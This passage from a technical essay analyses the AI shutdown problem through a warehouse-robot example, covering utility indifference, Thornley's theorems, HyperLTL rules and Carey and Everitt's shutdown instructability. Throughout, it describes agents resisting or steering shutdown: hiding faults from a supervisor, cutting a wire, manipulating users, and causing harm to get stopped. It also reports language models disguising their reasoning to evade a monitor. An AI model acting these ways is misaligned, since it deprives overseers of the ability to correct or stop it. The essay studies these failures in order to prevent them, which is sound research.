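Here v is the value of an uninterrupted shift after the manipulation (9), χ is the value lost by manipulating (1), q is the chance that the button isn't pressed without the manipulation (0.5), and δ is how much the manipulation raises that chance (0.4). The result is 9 − 0.5 × 1/0.4 = 7.75.

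Theorem 2 covers the opposite case, an agent that values shutdown too highly. Suppose the agent can raise the chance of a button press from 50% to 90% by exaggerating the fault, which again reduces the value of continuing by 1, to 9. If c is the value of shutting down, exaggerating is worth 0.1 × 9 + 0.9c and a plain report is worth 5 + 0.5c, so the agent exaggerates if c is above 10.25. If the agent cannot reach the button itself, it may deliberately cause harm so that someone else presses it.

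An agent with c between 7.75 and 10.25 does neither. But if each manipulation lowers the agent's utility by only 0.01, the safe range shrinks to between about 9.98 and 10.003. Soares and colleagues therefore set c equal to the most the agent could get without a press, which is 10 here. c must also be updated when that maximum changes. If a large order raises the value of an uninterrupted shift to 15, an agent with c still at 10 has a reason to hide the fault again.

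The correction term described earlier keeps the two cases equal as circumstances change. An agent with this term won't give up any utility to change the chance of a press, but it can still steer whether the button is pressed. Soares and colleagues show this with a coin toss that is worth 10 to the agent if it lands heads and 0 if it lands tails. The agent can watch the toss, or it can build a small arm that presses the shutdown button on tails.

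1. The correction term makes the agent value each action by what it expects if nobody presses the button.
2. If it watches, the coin is equally likely to land either way, so watching is worth 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 0 = 5.
3. If it builds the arm, the button stays unpressed only when the coin lands heads. Given no press, the agent is certain of 10.
4. It builds the arm.

By the same reasoning, the agent would dismantle an arm that pressed the button on heads. If people tended to shut it down after what it considered very good news, it would have an incentive to change that tendency. Soares and colleagues suggest that counterfactual reasoning might solve this. The agent would ask what would happen if nobody pressed the button, instead of what is likely given that nobody did.

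These results concern agents that maximize expected utility. Thornley (2024), in *The shutdown problem*, proves a similar one for a wider class. In what he calls a *shutdown-influencing state*, an agent has three options. It can leave the button alone, try to prevent a press, or try to cause one. The choice changes only the chance of a press and nothing about what follows a press or its absence. His First Theorem assumes six things about the agent:

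- Its preference between two prospects doesn't depend on which others are available.
- It predicts what it would do at the next step and uses the prediction to evaluate its present options.
- It doesn't care whether it tried to manipulate the button, provided that everything else is the same.
- Moving probability between prospects it is indifferent between makes no difference to it.
- Its preferences are transitive: if it likes X at least as much as Y, and Y at least as much as Z, it likes X at least as much as Z.
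- It prefers X to Y exactly when it prefers a higher chance of X, with Y otherwise, to a lower one.

Suppose the supervisor presses the button with probability 0.3 after a plain report, 0.1 after a selective report and 0.6 after an alarming one. An agent that prefers to keep running estimates its chance of doing so at 70%, 90% and 40%, respectively, and by the last assumption it sends the selective report. An agent that prefers to be stopped sends the alarming one.

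Thornley also argues that useful agents will usually have such a preference. Suppose an agent's job is to discover facts, and it prefers more facts to fewer when comparing two short runs or two long runs. If each run yields zero to five facts, there are 36 pairs of a short run and a long run. An agent that can rank every pair of prospects consistently can lack a preference in at most six of them. In his Third Theorem, Thornley shows that patient agents will give up some of what they value to manipulate the button. In one example, the agent sacrifices 50 facts now to prevent a shutdown and discover 101 facts later.

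Thorstad replies that these states leave out the human's request. He adds a step in which a person may ask the agent to shut down before it chooses. The request then gives the agent a reason to stop, as in the CIRL framework. An agent that respects people's wishes also won't be indifferent between ignoring a request and honouring it, so the third assumption fails. This answer is reasonable for an agent that has received a request, but an agent that leaves a fault out of its report acts earlier, and if the report hides the fault successfully, nobody makes a request. The agent may still report honestly out of concern for people's wishes, but it must then have that concern without a request to prompt it.

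### What one run shows

Suppose the log of a shift records a worn brake pad, a report that doesn't mention it, and no button press. The log shows the omission, but not whether the supervisor would have pressed the button if she had known about the pad, since she might have thought it good for another week. If the log records only *press*, *arrive*, *halted* and *intact*, it doesn't show the omission either, and a shift in which the supervisor was misled looks the same as one in which she had no reason to press.

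Many runs can show what one cannot. Suppose again that she presses in 30% of such shifts after a plain report and in 10% after a selective one. We want a test that raises a false alarm only 5% of the time if the reports make no difference, and detects a difference of this size 80% of the time. The usual formula for comparing two proportions gives the number of runs needed with each kind of report:

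**n = (1.96 × √(2 × 0.2 × 0.8) + 0.84 × √(0.3 × 0.7 + 0.1 × 0.9))² / (0.3 − 0.1)² ≈ 62**

The 0.2 is the average of the two press rates, and 1.96 and 0.84 come from the chosen error rates. The test needs 124 shifts in total. Subtler steering takes far longer to detect. If the selective report lowers the press rate only from 30% to 25%, the test needs about 1,250 shifts of each kind. The test is also slow when presses are rare. With press rates of 0.3% and 0.1%, it needs about 7,800 shifts of each kind, which would take 14 years in a warehouse with three shifts a day.

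Somebody other than the agent must also decide at random which report the supervisor receives. Otherwise the agent might report selectively only when faults are small, and small faults would have led to fewer presses anyway. Since nobody should deceive a supervisor about real brakes, the experiment has to run in a simulator, where she may behave differently.

Even a clear result would show only that the reports influence her. Whether this counts as steering depends on whether the requirement forbids the influence itself, an incentive to influence her, or an attempt to influence her.

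### No influence

In 1982, Joseph Goguen and José Meseguer proposed *noninterference*, a strict definition of having no influence in computer security. One group of users does not interfere with another if deleting all of the first group's commands would change nothing that the second group sees. For the robot, this means that deleting the agent's commands would not change whether the button is pressed.

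HyperLTL, an extension of LTL with variables for whole traces, can express hyperproperties such as this one:

**∀π ∀π′. (press<sub>π</sub> ↔ press<sub>π′</sub>) W (in<sub>π</sub> ≠ in<sub>π′</sub>)**

For any two runs π and π′, the supervisor presses the button at the same steps in both, unless and until their inputs differ. The inputs, written *in*, are everything the agent doesn't control, such as deliveries, worn parts, which supervisor is on duty and how cautious she feels that day.

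In run A, the agent reports a worn pad and the supervisor presses the button. In run B, the same pad is worn, but the agent doesn't mention it and the supervisor doesn't press. The pair violates the formula, though neither run does so alone. This also proves that no trace property is equivalent to the formula. A system whose only run is A satisfies the formula, because A agrees with itself, and so does a system whose only run is B. An equivalent trace property would therefore have to contain both runs, so a system whose only runs are A and B would satisfy the property but violate the formula.

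The proof also shows that the definition misses an agent that always conceals worn pads. Such an agent produces only runs like B, so by this definition it has no influence. To detect it, we need to compare its runs with those of a reference agent that sends plain reports, and somebody has to decide what a plain report contains.

In another respect the formula is far too strong. If the robot drives into a shelf in one run and not in another, the supervisor should press in only the first, but the formula counts the difference as a violation. We can allow for this with another exception:

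**∀π ∀π′. (press<sub>π</sub> ↔ press<sub>π′</sub>) W (in<sub>π</sub> ≠ in<sub>π′</sub> ∨ work<sub>π</sub> ≠ work<sub>π′</sub>)**

Here *work* is the part of the robot's work that the supervisor can observe directly, for instance through a camera. The robot may now influence her by working well or badly, but not by sending messages. The formula is close to the definition of steering used here, except that an honest fault report that leads to a press would violate it. A corrigible agent should send such reports, so the formula also needs an exception for honest messages. We would then have to define honesty, and HyperLTL cannot supply the definition.

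The formula also assumes that the supervisor always makes the same decision given the same inputs. If we can't record how cautious the supervisor feels, two shifts with identical records may end differently for reasons unrelated to the agent. We could require equal press probabilities instead, but checking them takes at least as many runs as the test above.

### No incentive

The 2015 requirement is that an agent have no incentive to prevent or cause a button press. Hudson turns this into a definition, under which a goal is corrigible if the agent's best actions would stay the same in a world where corrections sent through the proper channel left its goal unchanged. If its best actions would change, the prospect of a correction was affecting its choice.

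We can apply this to the agents with c = 7 and c = 8 from the first section. If a press had no effect on them, reporting the fault would be worth 10 and hiding it 9, so both agents would report. When a press does stop them:

| | Reporting | Hiding | Best action |
|---|---|---|---|
| c = 7 | 8.5 | 8.8 | hide |
| c = 8 | 9.0 | 8.9 | report |

The agent with c = 7 changes its choice, so it has an incentive to steer. The agent with c = 8 doesn't change its choice here, but the definition covers every situation. If the penalty for hiding a different fault is only 0.5, the threshold from Theorem 1 rises to 8.875, and this agent hides that fault.

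A log doesn't show incentives, so engineers would have to approximate the definition. They could, for instance, disconnect the button for a copy of the agent, tell the copy they have done so, and compare its choices with the original's. As with test presses, this works only if the agent doesn't suspect a test.

Thorstad describes a way to measure something similar in small simulated worlds. Carissa Cullen and colleagues train agents to have no preference between runs of different lengths. They measure *neutrality* by how evenly an agent spreads its runs over the available lengths:

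**Neutrality = −Σ<sub>l</sub> P(l) log<sub>2</sub> P(l)**

P(l) is the probability that a run has length l. With two possible lengths, an agent that reaches each half the time scores 1, and an agent that reaches the longer one 90% of the time scores about 0.47. A single run has only one length, so observing it gives almost no information about the score. A perfectly neutral agent that can postpone its shutdown still does so in half its runs, and this may not reassure the supervisor. Thorstad also objects that a neutral agent passes up longer runs in which it could have done much more.

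### No attempt

Thornley instead requires that the agent not *try* to prevent or cause a press. This concerns intention, which Joseph Halpern and Max Kleiman-Weiner defined formally in 2018. Roughly, an agent acts in order to affect an outcome if another action would have been at least as good for the agent, had that outcome been the same under both actions.

By this definition, the agent with c = 7 hides its fault in order to prevent a press. If reporting led to the same 10% chance of a press as hiding, reporting would be worth 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 7 = 9.7, more than the 8.8 the agent gets from hiding, so the agent would report.

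An agent with the correction term judges its actions as if nobody will press the button. Suppose a full report takes a few minutes to write, so a shift is worth 10 with a short report and 9.9 with a full one. The agent sends the short report, which leaves out the worn pad. It would do so even if the report had no effect on the supervisor, so it isn't trying to influence her. Still, both agents omit the same fault, and either omission makes her less likely to press the button.

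Hudson mentions a related gap in a footnote. The construction discourages an agent from preventing corrections only when doing so uses time or other resources, so the people who set up the channel should make sure that disrupting it uses at least a little. Leaving a line out of a report saves the time needed to write it, so the construction doesn't discourage that.

A language model often writes out its reasoning before it acts, and a monitor that reads this reasoning may catch the model planning to keep the supervisor calm. Finding no such plan proves little, because the model may have disguised its reasoning. The language models Hudson tested sometimes did this to avoid being caught by a monitor and shut down.

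Banning only attempts to influence whether the button is pressed is too weak, because the effect matters more to the supervisor than the motive. The next section covers a proposal that avoids the question of motive by requiring that the human stay vigilant.

### When the press is a free input

The shield's model avoided all these difficulties because the environment could press the button at any step, whatever the agent had done. In the model of Soares and colleagues, the probability of a press depends on the agent's first action, and in Thornley's states it depends on which of the three options the agent takes. The shield's game has no such probability, only a set of possible presses. A reassuring message does not change that set, so in the game it is equivalent to any other harmless action.

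We could include the supervisor in the model. Suppose she is either worried or content, she presses the button only when worried, and the message "all clear" keeps her content for ten steps. The robot must still halt within two steps of a press. Since she cannot press during those ten steps, the shield lets the robot drive at speed 3, provided that it slows down before she may worry again. A planner that maximizes the number of pallets moved would therefore send the message whether or not it was true.

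It is therefore still safer for the halting rule to assume that the button press is a free input, but the engineers then need separate rules for how the agent may influence the supervisor's beliefs.

### Turning a counterfactual into a rule

A report misled the supervisor if she would have pressed the button after reading a better one. Researchers who study security protocols make similar claims when they decide whom to blame for a leak. *Verifying Accountability for Unbounded Sets of Participants (Full Version)* (Morio and Künnemann, 2020) uses the example of a database that a manager can open alone but employees can open only in pairs. A group is to blame for a leak if it would still have happened even if everyone outside the group had behaved honestly, and no smaller group would have been enough. If the manager and one employee both misbehaved, the manager alone is to blame.

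The first half of this definition compares runs. For every run with a leak, there must be another possible run in which only the blamed people misbehave and the same kind of leak occurs. Morio and Künnemann point out that this is a hyperproperty, while the verification tool they use, Tamarin, checks formulas about single runs. They get around this by adding assumptions:

- Each kind of leak can occur by itself in some run.
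- The roles in a leak belong to different people.
- People in the same role are interchangeable, so swapping their names in a possible run gives another possible run.
- A run that contains just one of the original leaks, with only the blamed people misbehaving, counts as a fair comparison.

It is then enough to find, for each kind of leak, one run in which that leak occurs once, alone, and only the blamed people misbehave. If employees 3 and 4 can cause a leak together, swapping names shows that employees 1 and 2 can too. Tamarin verifies the first two assumptions, and checking how the protocol is written can establish the third. The last is a decision about what makes a comparison fair, and no tool verifies it.

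Supervisors aren't interchangeable in this way, but another assumption can do the same job. Suppose the warehouse has a written policy that the supervisor presses whenever a report lists a class A fault, and she always follows it. Suppose also that sensors outside the agent's reach record every such fault. If a report omits one, we know that she would have pressed after a complete report, and we don't need a second run to prove it. The requirement becomes

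**G(fault<sub>A</sub> → F<sub>≤2</sub> listed<sub>A</sub>)**

Within two steps of every class A fault, the report must list it. This is a safety property.

The formula relies mainly on the assumption that the supervisor only applies a policy. If that were true, software could press the button for her. But people supervise the agent largely because something may go wrong that no policy mentions, and the formula is vacuously true for such a fault.

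### Rules that still help

Other rules about recorded events restrict particular ways of steering without defining steering as a whole. Thornley lists many methods a capable agent might use. The table gives a trace rule for each of several methods, and something each rule misses.

| Way of steering | Rule about events | What the rule misses |
|---|---|---|
| Pressing or blocking the button | No command from the agent reaches the button, relay or console | A helper program or a technician does it for the agent |
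| Hiding a fault | Every fault the sensors record appears in the report | Faults that no sensor records |
| Misleading arguments, promises or threats | The agent sends only fixed forms, at fixed times | Choosing the work that the form will describe |
| Enlisting other agents | The agent sends no messages outside a registered group | Traces it leaves where others will find them, such as notes in a shared file |
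| Installing a decoy button | The agent changes nothing on the console | A decoy somewhere else |

The fixed form probably helps most. A form with eight yes-or-no boxes allows only 256 reports, while free text gives the agent room for almost any argument. If sensors fill in every box, the agent can influence the report only by changing what the sensors find, for example by skipping the brake test that would have revealed the worn pad. The rules should therefore require the test in every shift.

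The supervisor loses information this way, because the robot can't use a form to explain that it heard a noise it couldn't identify. One compromise is to send the form to the supervisor and free text to an engineer who has no say over the button. The robot could then try to persuade the engineer to speak to the supervisor, but that would take longer, and the engineer could later describe what happened.

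Like the penalties that Soares and colleagues rejected, such rules leave the agent a reason to look for gaps, and Hudson adds that it may notice channels that people missed. Thornley argues that training an agent to dislike manipulation may produce an aversion that is too narrow, covering only the methods that came up in training, or too weak, so that a large enough gain outweighs it. Enforced trace rules can also be too narrow, but a large gain can't outweigh them, because an agent with no channel for free text can't use one however much it would gain. This is an advantage over training alone, and developers can use both.

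### Whether an agent may cause a press

Thornley forbids causing a press as well as preventing one, while Thorstad forbids only prevention. Whether an agent causes or prevents a press depends partly on the baseline. Suppose the chance of a press is 30% after a plain report and 10% after a selective one. Sending the selective report prevents presses if the plain report is the baseline, but sending the plain report causes them if the selective one is. Thornley's baseline is the case where humans have total control over the button, but this doesn't determine how much the agent should tell them.

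Theorem 2 supports Thornley's ban, since an agent that prefers to be stopped may do damage to get stopped. But banning every way of causing a press would also prevent an agent that has lost control of its forks from requesting help. In the warehouse, we can separate the two cases by letting the agent send one standard message, "please stop me", with a reason code, at most once an hour. Ordinary safety rules already forbid damage, whatever its purpose. This arrangement suits Thorstad's version, and the log records each request. An agent could still send false reason codes to get itself stopped. The warehouse would then lose working time, but this is unlikely to hurt anyone.

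Goldstein and Robinson (2024), in *Shutdown-seeking AI*, go much further and propose agents whose only final goal is to be shut down. People make such an agent useful by putting obstacles between it and the button. In one example, the button is in a safe with a cryptographic lock, and people offer access in exchange for completed tasks. If the agent learns to hack, it opens the safe and turns itself off instead of using the ability against people, so the button works as a tripwire for dangerous abilities. Goldstein and Robinson also expect this goal to be easier to train than the exact balance that indifference needs, because developers can simply reward the agent for shutting down.

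This gives the agent the incentive that Theorem 2 warns about. Goldstein and Robinson answer that the failures are safe and that developers can learn from them. If an agent that should draw cute animals produces disturbing pictures to get itself switched off, developers can restart with a new version and make misbehaviour less rewarding. Goldstein and Robinson suggest a *slow shutdown*, which cuts the agent's computing power until it is almost off and can do nothing to speed up the rest of the shutdown. The agent may then get shut down sooner by doing the assigned task.

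This answer is more convincing for a system that generates pictures than for a robot that moves pallets. A robot whose goal is to be shut down could drop a load next to a worker, and the developers would learn from the failure too late. A slow shutdown may also break the halting rule, which requires a full stop within a few steps of a press, unless an agent that is still running but can't act counts as "halted". Goldstein and Robinson concede that their agents may not be especially corrigible, because an agent with this goal may resist attempts to change the goal.

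The log so far records only that somebody pressed the button, but monitoring such an agent with a tripwire also requires recording who pressed it. A press by the supervisor is an ordinary stop, but if the agent opened the safe and pressed the button itself, the agent has an ability that its developers hoped it lacked.

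## Shutdown instructability: a behavioural definition that includes the human

If the robot leaves a worn brake pad out of its report, the supervisor is just as badly informed whether it meant to mislead her or only to save time. In *Human Control*, Carey and Everitt (2023) define a version of corrigibility, called *shutdown instructability*, that leaves motives out. Roughly, the human asks for shutdown whenever she should, the agent then shuts down, and shutting down does no harm on average.

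### The model and the "do" operator

The model has five main variables, and each can influence the ones after it:

- **D<sub>1</sub>**: the agent's first decision, such as what to write in its report.
- **H**: the human's request. H = 0 means that she asks for shutdown, and H = 1 that she doesn't.
- **D<sub>2</sub>**: the agent's second decision, such as whether to brake.
- **S**: the shutdown event. S = 0 means that the agent and all its subagents have shut down.
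- **U**: the human's utility, with 0 as the neutral level.

D<sub>2</sub> and S are separate because an agent may decide to shut down but fail to do so, for instance if its first decision started a helper that nobody can stop. The human may also shut the agent down regardless of what it decides. The model covers a single request and has no deadlines. For a longer run, Carey and Everitt apply it again at each time step, with D<sub>1</sub> representing all the agent's earlier decisions.

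Each variable except the two decisions has a function that computes its value from other variables and random noise. The agent's policy π supplies the functions for D<sub>1</sub> and D<sub>2</sub>. An *intervention*, written do(H = 0), replaces the function for H with the constant 0 and keeps every other function the same. The forced request can change variables downstream of H, but not the agent's first decision.

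This differs from looking only at the cases where a request happened to occur. Suppose the robot drives at speed 3 a fifth of the time and can't stop by the deadline at that speed, but the supervisor only presses the button when it is going slower. If a late stop counts as a failure, every press succeeds, so P(S = 0 | H = 0) = 1. If somebody forced a press at a random moment, the robot would stop in time only four times out of five, so P(S = 0 | do(H = 0)) = 0.8.

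### Obedience, vigilance and caution

A policy is shutdown instructable if it meets three conditions.

- **Obedience**: P<sup>π</sup>(S = 0 | do(H = 0)) = 1. If an intervention made the human request shutdown, the agent and its subagents would certainly shut down.
- **Vigilance**: if E<sup>π</sup>[U | pa<sup>H</sup>] < E<sup>π</sup>[U<sub>S=0</sub> | pa<sup>H</sup>], then H = 0. Here pa<sup>H</sup> is the information the human has, and U<sub>S=0</sub> is her utility if an intervention shut the agent down. Whenever that information makes continuing worse in expectation than shutdown, she requests shutdown. The policy must ensure this with probability 1.
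- **Caution**: E<sup>π</sup>[U<sub>S=0</sub>] ≥ 0. On average, shutting the agent down leaves the human no worse off than the neutral level.

A vigilant human may request shutdown more often than necessary. Someone who always presses the button is vigilant even if she knows nothing, and better information about the agent lets her remain vigilant while requesting shutdown less often. The definition also requires caution because an agent could otherwise avoid shutdown by making itself indispensable. For example, if a robot props up a shelf that would collapse without it, even a vigilant supervisor has a reason not to press the button.

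Carey and Everitt's example is a chatbot trained to keep a user talking for as long as possible. A fair coin decides whether the user values the conversation (l = 1) or not (l = 0). If the chatbot doesn't manipulate her, she asks it to stop exactly when l = 0. If it does, she asks it to stop exactly when l = 1. Continuing the conversation is worth 1 to her if she values it and −1 if she doesn't, and shutdown is worth 0. The table compares two of Carey and Everitt's policies, *respect-obey* and *manipulate-invert*, with a third that manipulates the user and then obeys her.

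| Policy | User dislikes the conversation | User values it | Expected utility | Obedient | Ensures vigilance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Respect-obey | asks it to stop; it stops | doesn't ask; it continues | 1/2 | yes | yes |
| Manipulate-obey | doesn't ask; it continues | asks it to stop; it stops | −1/2 | yes | no |
| Manipulate-invert | doesn't ask; it stops | asks it to stop; it continues | 1/2 | no | yes |

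Obedience isn't enough, because under manipulate-obey the chatbot follows every request and the user still loses on average. Manipulate-invert stops in exactly the same cases as respect-obey and is worth just as much to the user, but it fails the definition, and only on obedience. The user still counts as vigilant because the chatbot never continues when she would be better off without it, so she never needs to ask it to stop.

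### Why an instructable agent is beneficial

Carey and Everitt call a policy *beneficial* if the human's expected utility is at least 0, and they prove that every shutdown instructable policy is beneficial. Some invented numbers for the warehouse illustrate the proof. The brakes are fine on nine shifts in ten, and a full shift is then worth 5 to the supervisor and a stopped one 1. On the other shifts a brake pad is worn, and continuing is worth −20 and stopping −2. The robot reports every worn pad.

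1. Divide everything the human might observe into two groups, according to whether continuing is worse in expectation than shutdown. A report of a worn pad belongs to the group where it is worse.
2. In that group, vigilance means that she requests shutdown, and obedience means that the agent shuts down. Her expected utility is therefore the same as under a forced shutdown, here −2.
3. In all other cases, continuing is at least as good as shutdown. Here it is worth 5 instead of 1.
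4. Averaging over both groups gives E[U] ≥ E[U<sub>S=0</sub>]. In the warehouse, this is 0.9 × 5 − 0.1 × 2 = 4.3 against 0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 2 = 0.7.
5. By caution, E[U<sub>S=0</sub>] ≥ 0, so E[U] ≥ 0 as well.

The averaging in step 4 also needs the human's observations not to depend on the agent's second decision, which comes after her request.

The converse is false, because manipulate-invert is beneficial without being instructable. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) proves that corrigibility and benefit to the human are logically independent in general. A corrigible robot that reports every fault and stops whenever its button is pressed can still do a lot of damage while its supervisor is asleep.

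### When no request ever comes

Carey and Everitt also define a weaker condition, obedience "on distribution":

**P<sup>π</sup>(S ≠ 0, H = 0) = 0**

Weak obedience requires that the probability of the human requesting shutdown and the agent failing to shut down is zero. Apart from the deadline, this is a probabilistic version of the halting formula, G(press → F<sub>≤m</sub> halted), which excludes every run with a press and no timely halt, even if such runs have probability zero.

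An agent that never lets a request occur satisfies both. Suppose the robot cuts its wire and then keeps the supervisor so content that she never presses the button. No run contains an unanswered press, but P(S = 0 | do(H = 0)) is 0, because a forced press would have no effect. Full obedience therefore rules out the cut wire from the moment of the cut, without a separate rule about "intact". Since S includes subagents, full obedience also rules out a door program that would have kept running. Carey and Everitt relate obedience to three items on the 2015 list: assisting with shutdown, keeping the safety measures working, and passing shutdown on.

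Other definitions are weaker. The one in *Quantifying stability of non-power-seeking in artificial agents* (2024) allows an agent to resist shutdown for a while, and even to influence the decision inappropriately, as long as it shuts down later. The paper describes shutdown instructability as stronger and more nuanced.

The proof that instructable agents are beneficial would work with the weak condition instead of full obedience, because step 2 uses only requests that a vigilant human actually makes. Full obedience matters if the human's values or behaviour change and she makes a request that she wouldn't have made before.

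The two conditions also need different evidence. Ordinary logs can test weak obedience, since a single press without a shutdown counts against it and many presses followed by shutdown count in its favour. But ordinary logs may provide no evidence about whether full obedience holds, however many there are, because a cut wire might not affect them until the supervisor presses. Testing full obedience therefore requires someone to know how the system is wired or to intervene. A randomly timed test press is such an intervention, because its timing doesn't depend on what the robot or the supervisor is doing.

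For language-model agents, *ShutdownMod* (2026) offers a way to do this with recorded runs. It reuses contexts from existing tasks and tests how a model responds to shutdown requests at different points in the interaction. This is close to do(H = 0), because the experimenter chooses when the request comes while the earlier steps stay the same. The method also works with new benchmarks and developers' own recordings, which is useful because fixed shutdown scenarios can leak into training data. However, a replay mainly tests the model's decision, D<sub>2</sub>. It can't show whether the relay in the warehouse works or whether a helper on another server would stop, and both affect S. A finite number of tests also can't establish a probability of exactly 1.

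### What the definition permits

Vigilance is less strict than noninterference, because it allows an honest fault report to lead the human to press the button. Carey and Everitt acknowledge that their definition also lets an agent manipulate the human's mood, her preferences, or her instructions about anything other than shutdown, if it does enough good to compensate. An agent might cure cancer while manipulating her into giving it more computing power, and it might even manipulate her into being vigilant.

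They write that a cautious agent that ensures vigilance can't avoid shutdown by threatening, deceiving or withholding information. The formula seems to leave at least one exception, because it compares expected utilities given what the human knows. Suppose the warehouse robot never reports worn pads, so the supervisor sees the same reassuring report on every shift. Given that report, continuing is worth 0.9 × 5 − 0.1 × 20 = 2.5 and stopping is worth 0.7, so she counts as vigilant if she never presses. If the robot would also obey a press, it is shutdown instructable, although its silence lowers her expected utility by 1.8 per shift compared with honest reporting. Continuing would become the worse option only if pads were worn on more than about 18% of shifts, and a vigilant supervisor would then have to stop the robot on every shift.

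Caution is also measured as an average, so the robot would still count as cautious if stopping on a worn-pad shift caused the supervisor a loss of 9 instead of 2, because 0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 9 = 0. Stopping a cautious agent can therefore cause her a large loss on exactly the shifts when she most needs to stop it.

Carey and Everitt's formula, however, requires obedience to every request, including an unreasonable one, though they accept that designers may need to limit users' control where requests would be harmful. Thorstad instead makes the requirement relative to specified circumstances, because the desirable shutdown behaviour may differ between them.

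Shutdown instructability is also a joint property of an agent and a particular human. The same robot running the same software may be instructable with an attentive supervisor but not with a tired one. If the tired supervisor has a full report of a dangerous fault and dozes off, vigilance fails even though the robot did everything right. The definition makes sense if the aim is a safe warehouse, but it means that a manufacturer can't certify the robot without considering who will supervise it.

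Monitors don't observe the expected utilities in the definition. The log of a quiet shift records that the supervisor didn't press the button, but whether she should have depends on what continuing was worth on average, given her information, the robot's policy and her own values. A bad outcome doesn't prove that she should have pressed it. If the robot that hides worn pads has an accident, the supervisor was still vigilant by this definition, because continuing had the higher expected utility.

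### Behaviour or intention

Under the 2015 definition, an agent must not *attempt* to manipulate or deceive its programmers, so formalizing the definition directly would probably require defining intention. Carey and Everitt see some appeal in that, but prefer to define instructability by behaviour and its consequences because this is easier to test. Testers don't need access to the agent's internals, and they don't have to assume that it maximizes a utility function.

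*The Reasons that Agents Act* (2024) narrows this advantage by defining *behavioural intention*. Under this definition, an agent intended certain outcomes if it observably changes what it does once those outcomes are fixed in advance. Comparing the robot with a copy whose button is disconnected would test this, also without knowledge of the robot's utility function. But the experimenter needs to know how the agent would adapt to such changes, and the proof that behavioural intention matches intention in the ordinary, subjective sense assumes that the agent remains optimal as its environment changes.

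Carey and Everitt's argument works best for obedience, which evaluators can test by pressing the shutdown button. Vigilance and caution refer to the human's true utility, which may be no easier to measure than an agent's intentions.

### Shutting down without being asked

Because instructability requires constant supervision, Carey and Everitt compare it with *shutdown alignment*, under which the agent shuts down whenever continuing would be worse in expectation than shutdown, given the human's information. The agent does this whether or not the human asks. Every instructable policy is also shutdown-aligned. A policy that is cautious and shutdown-aligned is beneficial by almost the same proof, since the conclusion of step 2 follows directly from shutdown alignment.

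Manipulate-invert is aligned but not instructable. Carey and Everitt prove that an aligned agent must be at least weakly instructable under four assumptions: it doesn't always shut down, its second decision determines whether it shuts down, it is cautious, and it is suitably uncertain about the human's values. The last assumption means that if the human requests shutdown or fails to be vigilant, the agent can't rule out that shutdown would be better for her. The result doesn't apply to manipulate-invert because it can work out the human's preference by reversing her request.

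This works only while the user wants what the chatbot thinks she wants. The researcher Alexander Turner proposed a test called *non-obstruction*. An agent passes if, were the human's values and behaviour to change, having it active would still be at least as good for her as shutting it down. Suppose the user comes to hate being ignored, so that a conversation that continues against her request has a utility of −10 for her. Manipulate-invert ignores her request half the time, so her expected utility falls to −5, while shutdown would give her 0. Respect-obey still gives her 1/2.

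Carey and Everitt prove that a policy is obedient and ensures vigilance if and only if it is non-obstructive under every change that doesn't make a vigilant human less vigilant. One direction repeats the proof of benefit for the changed human. The other starts from an agent that would ignore a request in some situation where the human currently makes none. If her behaviour changes so that she does make it, and her values change so that being ignored is extremely bad for her, the agent does worse than shutdown. Weak obedience wouldn't prevent this, because the request had probability zero before the change.

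Non-obstruction doesn't require caution. An agent that has made itself indispensable still satisfies non-obstruction, because the human is better off keeping it active than shutting it down.

### What the algorithms assume

Carey and Everitt examine four ways of producing such agents. The first is utility indifference, the method with the correction term. They prove that it yields a weakly instructable policy if four assumptions hold:

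- The actions that an indifferent agent chooses leave the human vigilant.
- After its first decision, the agent is still able to obey.
- Both possible instructions always have a nonzero probability.
- Every policy is cautious.

The agent that left the stop code out of its construction software violates the second assumption, because the machines can't halt when asked.

*Causal indifference* removes this fault. The agent chooses the policy that maximizes

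**E<sup>π</sup>[R<sup>N</sup> | do(H = 1)] + E<sup>π</sup>[R<sup>S</sup> | do(H = 0)]**

R<sup>N</sup> is the reward for the ordinary task, and R<sup>S</sup> is a shutdown reward that penalizes the agent for failing to shut down. The agent prepares for both instructions, and it gains nothing by changing the chance of a request, because the interventions fix H. With the numbers from the construction example, software without stop code scores 100 − 1,000 = −900 and software with it scores 99.9 + 0 = 99.9, so the agent writes the stop code. It also has no reason to build the arm that pressed the button on tails, because with H fixed at 1 the coin still lands tails half the time, and building the arm scores no higher than watching.

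Causal indifference gives a fully instructable agent if some obedient policy exists and the optimal policy ensures vigilance and is cautious. The vigilance assumption is the doubtful one. In one of Carey and Everitt's counterexamples, manipulating an operator earns the agent a little reward, and a manipulated operator sometimes fails to request shutdown when she wants it. Both kinds of indifferent agent manipulate her for the reward and disregard the effect on her request. The robot that sends a short report to save a few minutes makes the same choice, so removing the incentive to mislead the supervisor doesn't create an incentive to inform her.

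Carey and Everitt credit causal indifference to Jessica Taylor, who described another difficulty in *two problems with causal counterfactual utility indifference*. The agent plans for unlikely cases, and so acquires odd beliefs about how the button relates to people's intentions. For example, if it imagines that the button stays up whatever happens, it may have to plan for people who have tried to press the button and are looking for another way to stop the agent. Hudson's reward also depends on an imagined case, in which the agent refuses corrections.

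The third method is CIRL, in which the agent learns the human's values from her behaviour. Carey and Everitt show that the resulting agent is shutdown aligned if it can infer her values exactly, it knows what she has observed, it controls its own shutdown, and she never requests shutdown when continuing would be better. In their counterexample, an agent manipulates the human in a way that distorts her statements, then decodes them. If it is wrong about how the manipulation affects her, it infers the wrong preference and can do worse than shutting down.

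Their own proposal, *constrained optimisation*, is to maximize any reward function subject to obedience, vigilance and caution. If a policy that meets the three conditions exists, the algorithm returns one, because the constraints repeat the definition. But applying the constraints requires the human's true utility function, and developers who could supply it might as well build an agent that maximizes it. Protecting people from a mistake in that function was also a main purpose of corrigibility in 2015, and this algorithm couldn't do that.

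Carey and Everitt therefore suggest approximations. For vigilance, developers could train agents to explain the consequences of their plans, have AI advisers debate those plans, or use interpretability tools to detect lying. For caution, they could favour actions with small or reversible effects, which doesn't require full knowledge of the human's values. Carey and Everitt expect some of these methods to fall short, because vigilance has to hold with probability 1 and a single unexplained fault may be the one that warranted shutdown.

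## How much can be proved before deployment

Testing cannot establish that obedience and vigilance hold with probability 1, but a proof that covers the deployed agent could. Aran Nayebi's *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025; revised workshop version 2026) gives such a proof for a new design. It also shows that no general method can decide whether an arbitrary agent will stay corrigible.

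### Why Nayebi rejects a single reward

Nayebi begins with an agent that maximizes one stream of rewards, discounted by a factor γ below 1 at each step. The agent's world has three special features:

- The action OFF shuts the agent down, and it earns 0 forever after.
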